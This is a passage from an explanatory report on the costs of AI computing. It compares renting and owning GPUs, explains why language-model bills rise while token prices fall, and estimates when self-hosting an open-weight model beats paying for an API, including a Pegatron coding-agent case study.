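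A GPU can also be busy but inefficient, which affects owners and renters equally. Jiang and colleagues found that, on their four-GPU setup, handling one task at a time cost 1.9 times as much per task as handling a thousand in parallel. Handling ten at a time cost only 1.1 times as much.

Training usually comes in bursts. If the insurer's yearly retraining took 500 GPU-hours, renting at $3 per GPU-hour would cost $1,500, and buying even one GPU for the job would not make sense. Inference is steadier and is becoming the larger part of the rental market. Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $23.3 billion on rented AI computing for inference in 2026 and $19 billion for training.

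Many firms have some of each, and for them a mixture can be cheapest. Suppose a firm needs eight GPUs around the clock and another 16 during office hours. At $3 to rent and $1.89 to own, it would pay:

- $33,100 a month to own all 24,
- $26,000 to rent all of them as needed,
- $19,500 to own eight and rent the others in office hours.

If owning really costs $3.21, the mixture comes to $27,200 and renting everything is cheapest.

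### Costs outside the simple sum

An owned server needs an administrator to install it, update its software and deal with failures. A tenth of an engineer's time costs $23,100 a year, based on the annual cost of $231,000 worked out earlier. That adds 33 cents per GPU-hour across eight GPUs, but $2.64 for a firm with a single GPU, which is more than the GPU itself costs per hour. Half an engineer's time adds $1.65 per GPU-hour across eight GPUs but only 21 cents across 64. Renters also need someone to look after the software, so only the hardware work is an extra cost of owning.

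Besides enough capacity for the busiest hour, an owner may want a second server in case the first one breaks. If the second server normally sits idle, it doubles the cost of each useful hour. A firm can avoid this by renting a replacement from a cloud provider during a failure, if it has tested the switch and the provider has machines free.

Servers also come in awkward sizes. An insurer that bought an eight-GPU machine and needed one GPU would pay $15.12 per useful hour. It could buy a single card instead, at $25,000 to $35,000 according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), but would then need a server to put it in. (Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in this comparison.)

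Waiting for delivery can add to the cost of owning. IDC, a market research firm that tracks hardware sales, reports in *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) that power supply is the main obstacle to opening new data centres and that shortages of memory and storage parts can slow purchases. A buyer who has to rent eight GPUs around the clock during a three-month delay spends about $52,600 at $3 per GPU per hour, or 13% of the price of the $400,000 server.

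**Additional cloud charges.** The rental prices above cover the GPU and the computer around it. Boscoe and colleagues note that storage, networking and engineering time are extra. Clouds commonly also charge for moving data out. At an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte, moving out a year of the insurer's letters (250,000 scans of one megabyte each) would cost about $23. Moving out a 50-terabyte archive of medical images would cost $4,500, the same as 1,500 GPU-hours at $3 each. This fee matters most when a firm wants to leave its cloud provider, because it must then move all its data at once.

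A customer who commits to renting a machine for one or three years pays less per hour, but pays for every hour, used or not. If the discount were 40%, a GPU that rents for $3 an hour would cost $1.80, and committing would be cheaper than paying by the hour for anyone who needs the GPU more than 60% of the time. Utilisation doesn't affect the choice between committing and buying, because the customer pays around the clock either way. The firm can therefore compare the $1.80 directly with its own hourly cost of $1.89 or $3.21.

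Spot machines are unused capacity that a cloud provider sells cheaply and can take back at short notice. They suit training jobs that save their progress every few minutes. A service that has to answer customers at once would need a fallback.

### How many years a GPU stays useful

The server's lifespan is the most disputed number in the calculation. Jiang and colleagues assume three years for a buyer like themselves and four for a large cloud company, while Feng and Stiller assume five. In the table, only the number of years in the first formula changes, and the resale value stays at 10%.

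| Years of use | Owned cost per hour | Break-even against $3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.75 | 92% |
| 3 | $1.89 | 63% |
| 4 | $1.47 | 49% |
| 5 | $1.21 | 40% |
| 6 | $1.04 | 35% |

In 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of spreading the cost of their AI chips over too many years, which makes their profits look bigger. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, contrasts that view with the rental price of the H100. Nvidia released the chip in September 2022, and four years later it rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calls the company's hardware durable and productive, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

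The high rent is good evidence that a four-year-old GPU can still earn money, but weaker evidence about what it will earn over the next four years, because the Korean report attributes the increase to a shortage of newer chips. The H100 also rented for about half as much as Nvidia's newer B200, which rented for $6.75. If a B200 does more than twice as much work in an hour, it is already cheaper for that work.

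For an ordinary buyer, the accounting period matters less than this dispute suggests, because it changes the profit a company reports in a given year but not the money it spends. It matters more how long the server will be worth running, which is as long as its running costs stay below the price of renting the same work. Electricity, hosting and operations come to about 64 cents an hour in the estimates above, while H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. Even if that price fell 22% a year, the rate that Svanberg and colleagues assumed for computing, it would take nearly six years to reach 64 cents. The server may break, or no longer be able to hold the models the firm wants to run, well before then.

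### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Rental prices rose enough within a year to reverse the answer for some buyers.

| Date | Measure | Price per H100-hour | Compared with owning at $1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | Renting is cheaper |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | Owning is cheaper |
| May 2026 | Five online marketplaces | $1.80–2.00 | Break-even at 95% or more |
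| August 2026 | Ornn, a trading platform | $2.69 | Break-even at 70% |
| September 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 | Break-even at 58% |
| October 2026 | Index of actual transactions | $2.74 | Break-even at 69% |
| October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 | Break-even at 54% |

GMT8 Press reported the two contract prices, which come from an index in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a survey of specialist clouds and their customers. The May prices are from Jiang and colleagues, and the Ornn prices are from 정. The last two rows are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price was 29% above the transaction price in the same month, so a firm that compares its own costs with web listings will probably overestimate the cost of renting.

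The rows measure different things, so they don't form one series, but the contract price did rise 38% in five months. GMT8 Press described capacity as almost sold out, so renters couldn't count on finding a machine at all.

Later reports differ on whether rents are rising or falling. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, published on 4 December 2026, says B200 rents for immediate use were 28% higher in November than in May. Rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts, and these smaller increases may mean that the market expects the shortage to ease. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks. Both reports can be right, because rents can fall for a few weeks and still be higher than they were six months earlier.

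Buying has also become more expensive, with average server prices rising in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Owners who bought earlier are protected from both increases, but those who buy during a shortage risk losing resale value if cheaper machines arrive a year later.

### Reasons other than price

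Some organisations may not send their data to an outside company, whatever it charges. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give hospitals, government agencies and firms with trade secrets as examples, and describe keeping data on the organisation's own machines as one of two reasons to own them. But a law that requires data to stay in the country still allows an organisation to rent from a cloud data centre there, unless the law also restricts who may operate the machines.

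A team can control its model and data without owning the hardware. Boscoe and colleagues wanted to keep unpublished astronomy papers away from commercial AI services and to use a model they could inspect and change, so they ran an open-weight model on a single H100 at Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University. Owning the hardware does give more certainty that a supplier won't withdraw the machine or raise the price at the end of a contract.

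The best argument for renting, especially for a first project, is that a firm can stop renting if the project is cancelled. If it instead buys at $50,000 per GPU and cancels after one year, each GPU has cost $3.03 per hour even if the firm recovers half the price, and $5.32 if it recovers only a tenth. Since many machine-learning projects fail, it is sensible to rent until the system works and its use is steady, and then consider buying.

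### Who owns and who rents

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite IDC for the claim that on-premises systems made up 15.9% of world spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. IDC (2025) states that "cloud and shared environments" accounted for 84.1% of the $82.0 billion total. The 15.9% is the remainder, about $13 billion. It is reasonable to call this on-premises spending, but it doesn't measure the share of computing that ordinary businesses own instead of rent. IDC counts hardware purchases, and the biggest buyers on the cloud side are the cloud companies, which also use the hardware for their own products.

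The cloud share seems to be rising. IDC (2024) put it at 65% of spending on AI servers in the first half of 2024, and Fernandez (2026), also of IDC, put it at over 86% of the market in the third quarter of 2025. But IDC's method evidently changed in between. The 2024 release gave total spending of $31.8 billion for the first half of 2024, while the growth rate in the 2025 release implies about $30.8 billion for the second quarter of 2024 alone. Some of the increase may therefore come from counting more of the cloud companies' equipment.

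Gartner forecasts that customers will directly rent $42.3 billion of AI computing in 2026, compared with the $497 billion that IDC expects buyers to spend on AI hardware that year. The amounts aren't strictly comparable, since a cloud company pays for a server at once and collects rent on it for years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the hardware runs the cloud companies' own services or serves AI developers under separate deals. None of these figures shows how many firms own a server, because a single order from a cloud company can be worth more than those of thousands of small buyers combined.

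## Why do language-model bills rise while prices per token fall?

Language-model bills rise because customers use far more tokens per task, and give models more tasks, than they did when tokens cost more. If the price of a token falls by 80% but each task takes ten times as many tokens, the bill for the same number of tasks doubles. In November, Cawley (2026) summed up the year as "Token costs down, AI bills up" in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*.

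### What the vendor charges for

Vendors charge more for output tokens, which a model has to produce one at a time, than for input tokens, the text it reads. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, costs $1 and $3 on Amazon's cloud.

Suppose the insurer sends Opus 5.5 a 1,000-token letter with 3,000 tokens of instructions and gets a 50-token answer. The input costs 1.6 cents and the output 0.1 cents.

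Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The customer often can't see these reasoning tokens but pays for them as output. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens about each letter, the price per letter rises from 1.7 to 3.7 cents. The hidden share can be much larger. Bien's *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* describes a step in which Ergo charged for 4,749 output tokens and returned about 300. That cost 1.4 cents, but the same number of tokens would have cost 9.5 cents at the Opus price.

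Agents add two more costs because they work in steps and use tools such as a file search. The customer pays for whatever a tool returns, since it becomes input for the next step, and also pays for failed attempts.

### One repair in 31 rounds

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems and traced one repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 step by step. The repair took 31 rounds. In each round, the agent sent the whole conversation so far to the model, received a reply and usually ran a tool.

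The agent planned in round 1. By round 10 it was reading a test file and writing a program to reproduce the fault. It wrote a test script in round 17, ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, and summarised the fix in round 31. The vendor therefore billed the developer for 31 requests to make one repair. Each request can include separate charges for new input, output, cache writes and cache reads, so the repair could incur up to 124 charges.

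Most of the input is repetition. If the conversation starts with $I$ tokens and each round adds $g$, the model reads this many tokens over $n$ rounds:

$$nI+g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If a conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 each round, the model processes 1.24 million input tokens over 31 rounds. The conversation is only 70,000 tokens long by the last round, so the model processes each token about 18 times on average.

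### What caching saves

With prompt caching, the vendor stores its processing of the opening part of a request and charges less when the next request begins the same way. Writing to the cache costs $5 per million tokens with Opus 5.5. The table assumes that reading from it costs 40 cents per million, a tenth of the ordinary input price, and that each round produces 500 output tokens.

| Part of the 31-round task | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
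|---|---|---|---|
| New text | 70,000 | $0.28 | $0.35 |
| Repeated text | 1,170,000 | $4.68 | $0.47 |
| Output | 15,500 | $0.31 | $0.31 |
| **Total** | | **$5.27** | **$1.13** |

Caching cuts this bill by 79%, but cost still grows faster than the number of rounds. Doubling the rounds from 31 to 62 raises the cached total to $2.99, which is 2.6 times as much.

The discount also depends on timing and unchanged text. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes after its last use, according to IBM's article *The price of AI is not the cost of AI* (Bellio, 2026). If a developer takes a six-minute break before round 20, the agent has to write 46,000 tokens to the cache again, which adds 21 cents to the task. A change in the text also breaks the match from that point on, so a program that puts the current time in its first line loses nearly the whole discount. The insurer handles 1,000 letters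 in an eight-hour day, or about one every 29 seconds, which would keep its cache active. Caching would cut the cost of its 3,000 tokens of instructions from 1.2 cents per letter to 0.12.

Researchers have found different parts of an agent's bill to be the largest. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads cost the most in every phase of Sonnet 4.5's work. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) measured 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 and found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. The split depends on each vendor's prices and on how often the cache works, so a firm should check its own invoices before deciding what to shorten. Fewer rounds would save money in both cases.

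### Cheaper tokens, bigger tasks

The price of a given level of ability has fallen. Amazon (2026) announced Ergo and reported that it solved 65.4% of software tasks from the company's own businesses, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 40.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, both among the best closed models of the previous generation. Reasoning has become cheaper too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of a reasoning model's tokens fell from 83 times that of an ordinary model's to 0.51 times within two quarters, as DeepSeek's open-weight R1 entered the market.

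The price of an individual model can still rise. Bellio points out that Google's list price for Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, to $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens.

Tokens per task have grown much faster than prices have fallen, mainly because people now give models different work. Bai and colleagues found that a coding agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. If both used the same mix of token types, the agent's task would still cost 12 times as much after a 99% price cut as the conversation did before it.

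Bills also depend on the effort level, a setting in many models that controls how much they reason. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every level, so the extra effort didn't improve its success rate. For GPT-5.6-sol on one set of programming tasks, going from low to very high effort raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. The number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, partly because agents check their own work more at higher effort. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably lower costs. Without reasoning, the smaller GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

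Vendors that charge by the token may have little reason to discourage heavier token use. Feng and Stiller measured three models with published prices and found that as a service generated more hidden attempts per question, the customer's bill rose faster than the cost of running the machines. A fixed price per answer reverses the incentive, so a vendor might do too little computing on hard questions. This argument about incentives doesn't show that any vendor pads its bills.

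Use per person is harder to measure. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes engineers at two companies where spending on tokens rose about tenfold in six months. It also describes "tokenmaxxing", in which developers run agents just to climb an internal ranking of token use. Some of the growth is therefore waste.

### When extra reasoning pays

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, tried to work out which tasks justify the extra tokens. They compared models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks, using 151 results in total. Most of the token counts came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the researchers ran some open-weight models themselves. Their measure, the Token Economy Score, is

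$$\text{TES}=\frac{\text{accuracy with reasoning}-\text{accuracy without}}{\text{tokens generated with reasoning}\,/\,\text{tokens generated without}}$$

with accuracy in percentage points. A model that gains five points by generating five times as many tokens scores 1, which the researchers treat as the point where reasoning starts to pay.

Average scores were above 1 for competition mathematics, programming and following detailed instructions, where each step depends on the one before. They were low for tests of knowledge, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned. The highest effort levels added little and sometimes made results worse. Moving from medium to very high effort raised GPT-5.2's result by 2.3 points in mathematics but lowered it by half a point in programming.

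But the threshold of 1 is arbitrary and can mislead a buyer. Suppose reasoning raises the insurer's accuracy from 90% to 95% and its output from 50 to 1,050 tokens per letter. The score is 5/21, or 0.24, which looks poor. But the extra tokens cost 2 cents per letter, while each misrouted letter takes up 10 minutes of a clerk's time, which costs $5. Five fewer errors per 100 letters save 25 cents per letter, about 12 times the cost of the extra tokens. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also puts a price on mistakes, which is more useful than the score. It found that reasoning models were the better buy on hard mathematics questions once a mistake cost more than 20 cents. That result is for models from 2025, and the 20-cent figure may have changed since.

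Reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost in Wani and colleagues' reasoning runs. Their benchmark questions are single requests, so the share would be lower for an agent that rereads a long conversation.

In one comparison, six open-weight models cost 2 to 26 times as much through a cloud API as on a self-owned server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. The gap depends heavily on what vendors charge. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-32B cost almost the same to run on the server, at $0.18 and $0.20 per million tokens, but their API prices were $3.60 and $0.52.

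The comparison assumes a busy server. At 10% of the measured output, the largest gap would shrink from 26 times to less than 3 times. The server would need only about 23 seconds a day to generate the insurer's roughly one million tokens. The researchers work for Lenovo, which sells servers, though they warn that an API may be cheaper for light or irregular use.

### Who went over budget

A change in billing exposed many firms to these costs in 2026. *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives* recounts how Anthropic and OpenAI moved some services from flat subscriptions to charges based on use. PagerDuty, a software company with 1,200 employees, was about to start using Anthropic's tools when its chief information officer, Eric Johnson, said of the bills, "I am preparing myself to be surprised." Josh Bersin's *AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* quotes the remark from The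 Information. IT Pro's *IT leaders are being stung by "unexpected" AI costs* describes a company thought to have spent a year's AI budget in four months and names Uber among the firms that have capped token use.

Surveys suggest that overruns are common, but the most alarming figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reports that 89% of organisations in research by the data-software firm Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs. That figure combines cancelled projects with sensible redesigns. Mavvrik, which sells cost-management software, surveyed 396 enterprises in April and May 2026. According to CIO Dive, a quarter had delayed or cancelled AI projects over unforeseen costs, and a third had imposed emergency spending freezes.

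Retool's *How tech leaders are handling AI cost management* is more informative because it reports both overspending and underspending. Of the 101 leaders surveyed, 43% had spent more than they budgeted and 24% had spent less. Only 7% had gone over "significantly". Retool also sells software, and a sample this small has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Some firms have spent less than they planned. In April 2025, 35% of leaders surveyed by the accounting firm EY expected their organisations to be spending at least $10 million on AI a year later. TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* reports that the actual share was 23%. Total AI spending includes much more than tokens, so it can fall short of plans even when the token bill exceeds its budget.

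### The cost of a finished task

A larger bill may be good value if the model finishes more work, so it is more useful to measure the cost per finished task. Bellio gives a made-up example in which 100 attempted bug fixes use $30 of tokens and developers accept 60 of them. The tokens cost 30 cents per attempt but 50 cents per accepted fix, excluding the cost of review and of fixing the remaining 40 bugs.

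Let $c$ be the cost of an attempt, $p$ the chance that it succeeds, and $F$ the cost of handling a failure, such as a developer's time to fix the bug by hand. The expected cost per task is

$$c+(1-p)F$$

Ergo and Opus 5.5 make a good test. On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo succeeded about 65% of the time and Opus about 85%. Ergo cost $1.41 per task, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) gives Amazon's statement that this was a tenth of the cost of Opus, which implies about $14.10. The two models cost the same overall when

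$$0.1c+0.35F=c+0.15F,\qquad F=4.5c$$

where $c$ is now the cost of an Opus attempt. Opus is cheaper once a failure costs more than about $63. At $231,000 a year and 2,000 hours, a developer costs $115.50 an hour, so the break-even point is 33 minutes of work.

A third option is to try Ergo first and use Opus only when Ergo fails. The last column shows the worst case for this option, where Opus can solve everything that Ergo can.

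| Developer time per failure | Ergo only | Opus only | Ergo, then Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $8.15 | $16.99 | $9.23 |
| 30 minutes | $21.62 | $22.76 | $15.01 |
| 1 hour | $41.84 | $31.43 | $23.67 |
| 4 hours | $163.11 | $83.40 | $75.65 |

Trying both in turn always costs less here than using Opus alone, and it costs less than using Ergo alone once a failure takes more than about 13 minutes to fix. But the table leaves out the cost of detecting a failure, which may be nearly zero for code with good automatic tests. When a clerk spends 3 minutes checking a letter, the check costs $1.50, about 40 times as much as the tokens.

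The success rates come from Amazon's private test of its own model. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Amazon reports 74.2% for Ergo and 71.3% for Opus, so Ergo would be both cheaper and more successful. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Ergo is 19 points behind Opus. The price gap also varies. Bien ran the same podcast-summarising job on both models and paid $0.21 to $0.35 for Ergo and $1.04 for Opus, which is three to five times as much. Opus returned 32 verified links and Ergo returned 20.

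### Caps, routing and smaller models

KPMG's *How AI running costs are shaping business decisions* (2026) found that only 40% of organisations set token or usage budgets. A spending cap on each task prevents the worst bills, but Bellio warns that it can stop an agent just before it finds a usable fix, so the firm pays for the tokens and gets nothing.

A generous cap on spending per run should do little harm. Smékal found that the cost of identical runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (one geometric standard deviation). If costs follow a lognormal distribution, a cap at twice the typical cost would stop about 1% of runs. Bai and colleagues saw costs differ by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, so the real share may be higher. But their most expensive runs were no more accurate than mid-priced ones and often reopened and re-edited the same files. Predicting the typical cost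 is harder, since models consistently underestimated their own token use. In Smékal's experiment, a single 11-cent trial run reduced the median error in predicting a new task's cost from 161% to 36%.

Routing sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, but it risks sending tasks to the wrong model because nobody can reliably tell which are hard. Bai and colleagues found only a modest link between how hard experts thought a problem was and how many tokens it took. Sun and colleagues found that models couldn't choose the right effort level from a task's description. It worked better to start at the lowest effort and switch to the highest only if the result failed a check. This matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest effort for all eight models, and cost less for most of the proprietary ones.

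Using a smaller model for everything is the simplest way to save money and the easiest to get wrong. Without caching, the insurer's 250,000 letters a year cost $9,250 on Opus 5.5, at 3.7 cents each. The same tokens would cost about $1,800 on the smaller Ergo, saving roughly $7,450 a year. But if Ergo misrouted one more letter in every 100, correcting the mistakes would take an extra $12,500 of clerks' time a year.

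## When is it cheaper to run a language model oneself than to pay for an API?

Running an open-weight model oneself is cheaper when the machines are in steady use, several teams share them, and the model is good enough for the task. A firm with light or irregular use should nearly always pay for an API. Published estimates of the break-even point range from nine days to 24 years, mostly because they are based on very different loads and API comparisons.

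### The Carnegie Mellon break-even model

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, set the cost of hardware and electricity against the API price of the same tokens. If the hardware costs $B$, its electricity costs $E$ a month, and an API would charge $A$ a month for the tokens it produces, the break-even time in months is

$$t^*=\frac{B}{A-E}$$

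One of their cases is Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 on average across four benchmarks. It needs four A100 GPUs at $15,000 each, or $60,000. These produce 400 tokens a second, which comes to 253.4 million tokens in 176 working hours a month. (The paper's text gives 160 hours, but its capacity figures match 176.)

Pan and colleagues count a third of the tokens as input and two thirds as output. At GPT-5's prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the API bill would be 84.5 × $1.25 + 168.9 × $10 = $1,795 a month. Electricity for the four GPUs costs $42 a month (1.6 kilowatts × 176 hours × $0.15). The firm saves $1,753 a month and recovers its $60,000 after about 34 months.

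The same method gives a break-even time of nine days for a small model on a $2,000 gaming card compared with Claude Opus 4, and 69 months for the much larger Kimi K2 compared with GPT-5.

### Testing the 34 months

The table changes one assumption at a time. An engineer costs $231,000 a year, as in the staffing section.

| Change to the Qwen case | Monthly saving | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,753 | 34 months |
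| 5% of an engineer's time | $790 | 76 months |
| 10% of an engineer's time | –$172 | never |
| $150,000 for the hardware | $1,753 | 86 months |
| Half the load | $876 | 68 months |
| Full load day and night | $7,271 | 8 months |
| Two input tokens for each output token | $1,014 | 59 months |
| API price falls 22% a year | $1,753 at first | 61 months |

Pan and colleagues leave staffing and maintenance to future work, and staff time is the most serious omission. If extra running costs exceed about $1,750 a month, the server never pays for itself, and that amount covers only about 15 hours of an engineer's time.

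The $60,000 also covers only the GPUs, not the computer that holds them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, whose hospital example appeared earlier, estimate that a complete server with four A100s costs about $150,000.

The ratio of input to output tokens is also doubtful. Many tasks have more input than output, and the insurer's letters have about 80 input tokens for each output token. APIs charge less for input than for output, so a firm that mostly needs documents read saves less by running its own model. The 59 months in the table may be too long, though, because a GPU can process input tokens in parallel and would handle more than the fixed 400 a second.

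At 50 million tokens a month, the Qwen server would take more than 14 years to pay for itself, although Pan and colleagues describe that volume as the point at which running a large model becomes viable, and later papers quote it as a break-even point. Their estimate that a firm can recover the cost of a small model within three months assumes a card running at its full capacity of roughly 100 million tokens a month, yet they apply it to firms using less than 10 million. EXAONE 4.0 32B, one of these small models, breaks even against GPT-5 after 2.3 months at full capacity, but after 29 months at 10 million tokens a month.

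### The same server at late-2026 prices

The next table uses the same $60,000 server and 253.4 million tokens but takes prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. The Ergo price is the Amazon price given above.

| API model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly API bill | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $7,433 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $3,717 | 16 months |
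| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,858 | 33 months |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, batch processing | $1 / $5 | $929 | 68 months |
| Amazon Ergo | $1 / $3 | $591 | 109 months |
| GPT-6 Luna, "flex" rate | $0.05 / $0.25 | $46 | over 1,000 years |

The top row is misleading because Qwen, a 2025 model that was about as good as GPT-5, is a poor substitute for Astra. If Qwen is good enough for the work, a cheap API model probably is too, so the lower rows are the fairer comparison. Luna at the flex rate, a discount that OpenAI is withdrawing, costs only $4 a month more than the server's electricity.

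Pan and colleagues also compare open-weight models only with closed ones. But many vendors rent out open-weight models by the token, so a firm can use one without running it. The hosted version of the same model is usually the strongest alternative to a firm's own server, since the quality is nearly identical.

An owner can replace Qwen with a newer open-weight model without paying for a licence, as long as the new model fits in the GPUs' memory. GLM-5.2, the highest-ranked open-weight model in July 2026, would not fit in the four A100s' 320 gigabytes, because it takes about 465 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter.

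### What a token costs at different loads

Because a GPU's hourly price is fixed, the cost of a token depends on how many requests arrive. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured this on H100s rented at $6.98 an hour, with requests of 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. The cost per million output tokens is

$$\frac{\text{price per GPU-hour}\times 10^6}{3600\times\text{output tokens per second}}$$

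At one request a second, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, produced about 255 tokens a second and cost $7.60 per million tokens. The cost fell to $0.79 at 10 requests a second and $0.37 at 25. Heavier loads reduced it only to $0.31, while the typical wait for the first word rose to more than two seconds. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model that occupied two GPUs, cost $15.25 per million tokens at one request a second, slightly more than the API price of $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's output. Patil didn't apply the vendors' discounts for caching, batch processing or large contracts, which would favour the API.

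The insurer receives a letter every 29 seconds. Renting an H100 for 2,000 office hours a year at $3 an hour would cost it $6,000, which is less than the $9,250 it would pay for Opus 5.5 but more than three times the $1,800 it would pay for Ergo. A tenth of an engineer's time would add $23,100, bringing the cost of the GPU option to $29,100, much more than either.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, a mid-sized hospital that sends 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, every day of the year. At the prices of the older GPT-4o, this would cost about $900,000 a year (their introduction gives $1.5 million), so a $150,000 server would pay for itself in two months. But 648,000 requests a day is a lot for one hospital, about 216 each if 3,000 people used the system daily. The server would also run only small models, with up to 30 billion parameters. At Luna's flex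 rate, the same tokens would cost about $21,000 a year, and the server would take seven years to pay for itself even if electricity and staff were free.

Estimates of how many tokens a GPU can produce also vary widely. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three small models on an A100 that rents for $2,241 a month. The GPU would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month to match an API price of $0.60 per million tokens, but the paper estimates its capacity at 288 million. It concludes that token prices alone don't justify renting one.

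That capacity looks far too low. It implies a speed of about 157 tokens a second at 70% utilisation, but Olympio and colleagues also measured more than 20 tokens a second per request with 200 users at once. If all 200 were receiving text, the GPU was producing over 4,000 tokens a second, or more than 7 billion a month at 70% utilisation. Patil's results for an A100 imply about 5 billion. A busy A100 can therefore probably beat an API price of $0.60 per million tokens, but not $0.15, which would require 14.9 billion tokens a month. A firm should measure the speed with its own requests before buying.

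### The Pegatron study

For *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) recorded eight weeks of real programming at Pegatron, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer where all three work. Most comparisons use price lists and benchmark speeds instead.

One developer worked on the company's AI platform for two 28-day periods. From 11 May to 7 June 2026, he used Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 through the API. From 8 June to 5 July, he used Opencode, an open-source agent, with GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2, compressed to four bits per parameter. The GLM models ran on four Nvidia B200 GPUs in the company's own cluster.

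The API bill was $8,785. It would have been $77,059 without prompt caching, which covered 99.3% of the input. For the local model, the researchers priced the four GPUs together at $16 an hour, roughly the market rent. Dedicated hardware would cost $10,752 for all 672 hours of the period. Sharing the hardware would reduce the cost to $2,560, which covers 160 hours, a standard working month, and assumes that other staff pay for the rest.

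The two periods produced similar amounts of code, about 76,000 and 80,000 new lines, excluding documentation. But the local model's code needed many more repairs. Programmers save their work in batches called commits, and a commit counted as a repair if its description contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". By this measure, 45.9% of commits were repairs with Opus (113 of 246) and 74.9% with GLM (275 of 367). The longest run of consecutive repairs was 18 commits with Opus and 58 with GLM.

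To put a price on this, Peng and colleagues allowed 15 minutes of the developer's time per repair, at $35 an hour.

| Cost over 28 days | Opus by API | GLM, shared | GLM, dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, upkeep and space | – | $893 | $893 |
| Repair time | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| **Total** | **$9,774** | **$5,859** | **$14,051** |
| Compared with the API | | 40.1% cheaper | 43.8% dearer |

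The result depends on who pays for the GPUs when the developer isn't using them. Peng and colleagues calculate that the local model stops being cheaper once the developer pays for more than about 405 of the 672 hours. The 160 hours are a billing convention, since both agents also worked unattended at night.

### How far the Pegatron result holds

The study records one person's work in detail, so it can't show what other developers would find. That person, Peng, knew what the study was testing. He didn't randomise the order of the models, so GLM always came second, on a codebase that had grown in the meantime. The agent software changed along with the model, and Anthropic designs Claude Code specifically for its own models. The authors also work for a computer hardware company, which has an interest in firms buying their own hardware.

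The higher repair rate is probably real for this set-up, because it appeared in small, medium and large changes and in both main programming languages. Many of the repairs in the Opus period fixed the testing system rather than the model's code, so the true gap in quality may be larger. But a keyword count can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of compression and the agent.

The financial result is more sensitive to assumptions. The $893 includes only about $30 for an engineer to run the cluster, because the researchers spread one salary over roughly 100 developers. But even if the engineer's whole salary, $3,125 a month in Taiwan, were charged to this one developer, the shared arrangement would still be 8% cheaper than the API.

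The developer's wage matters more. At $115.50 an hour, the American figure used earlier, the saving falls from 40% to 5%, and it disappears if a repair takes more than 17 minutes instead of 15.

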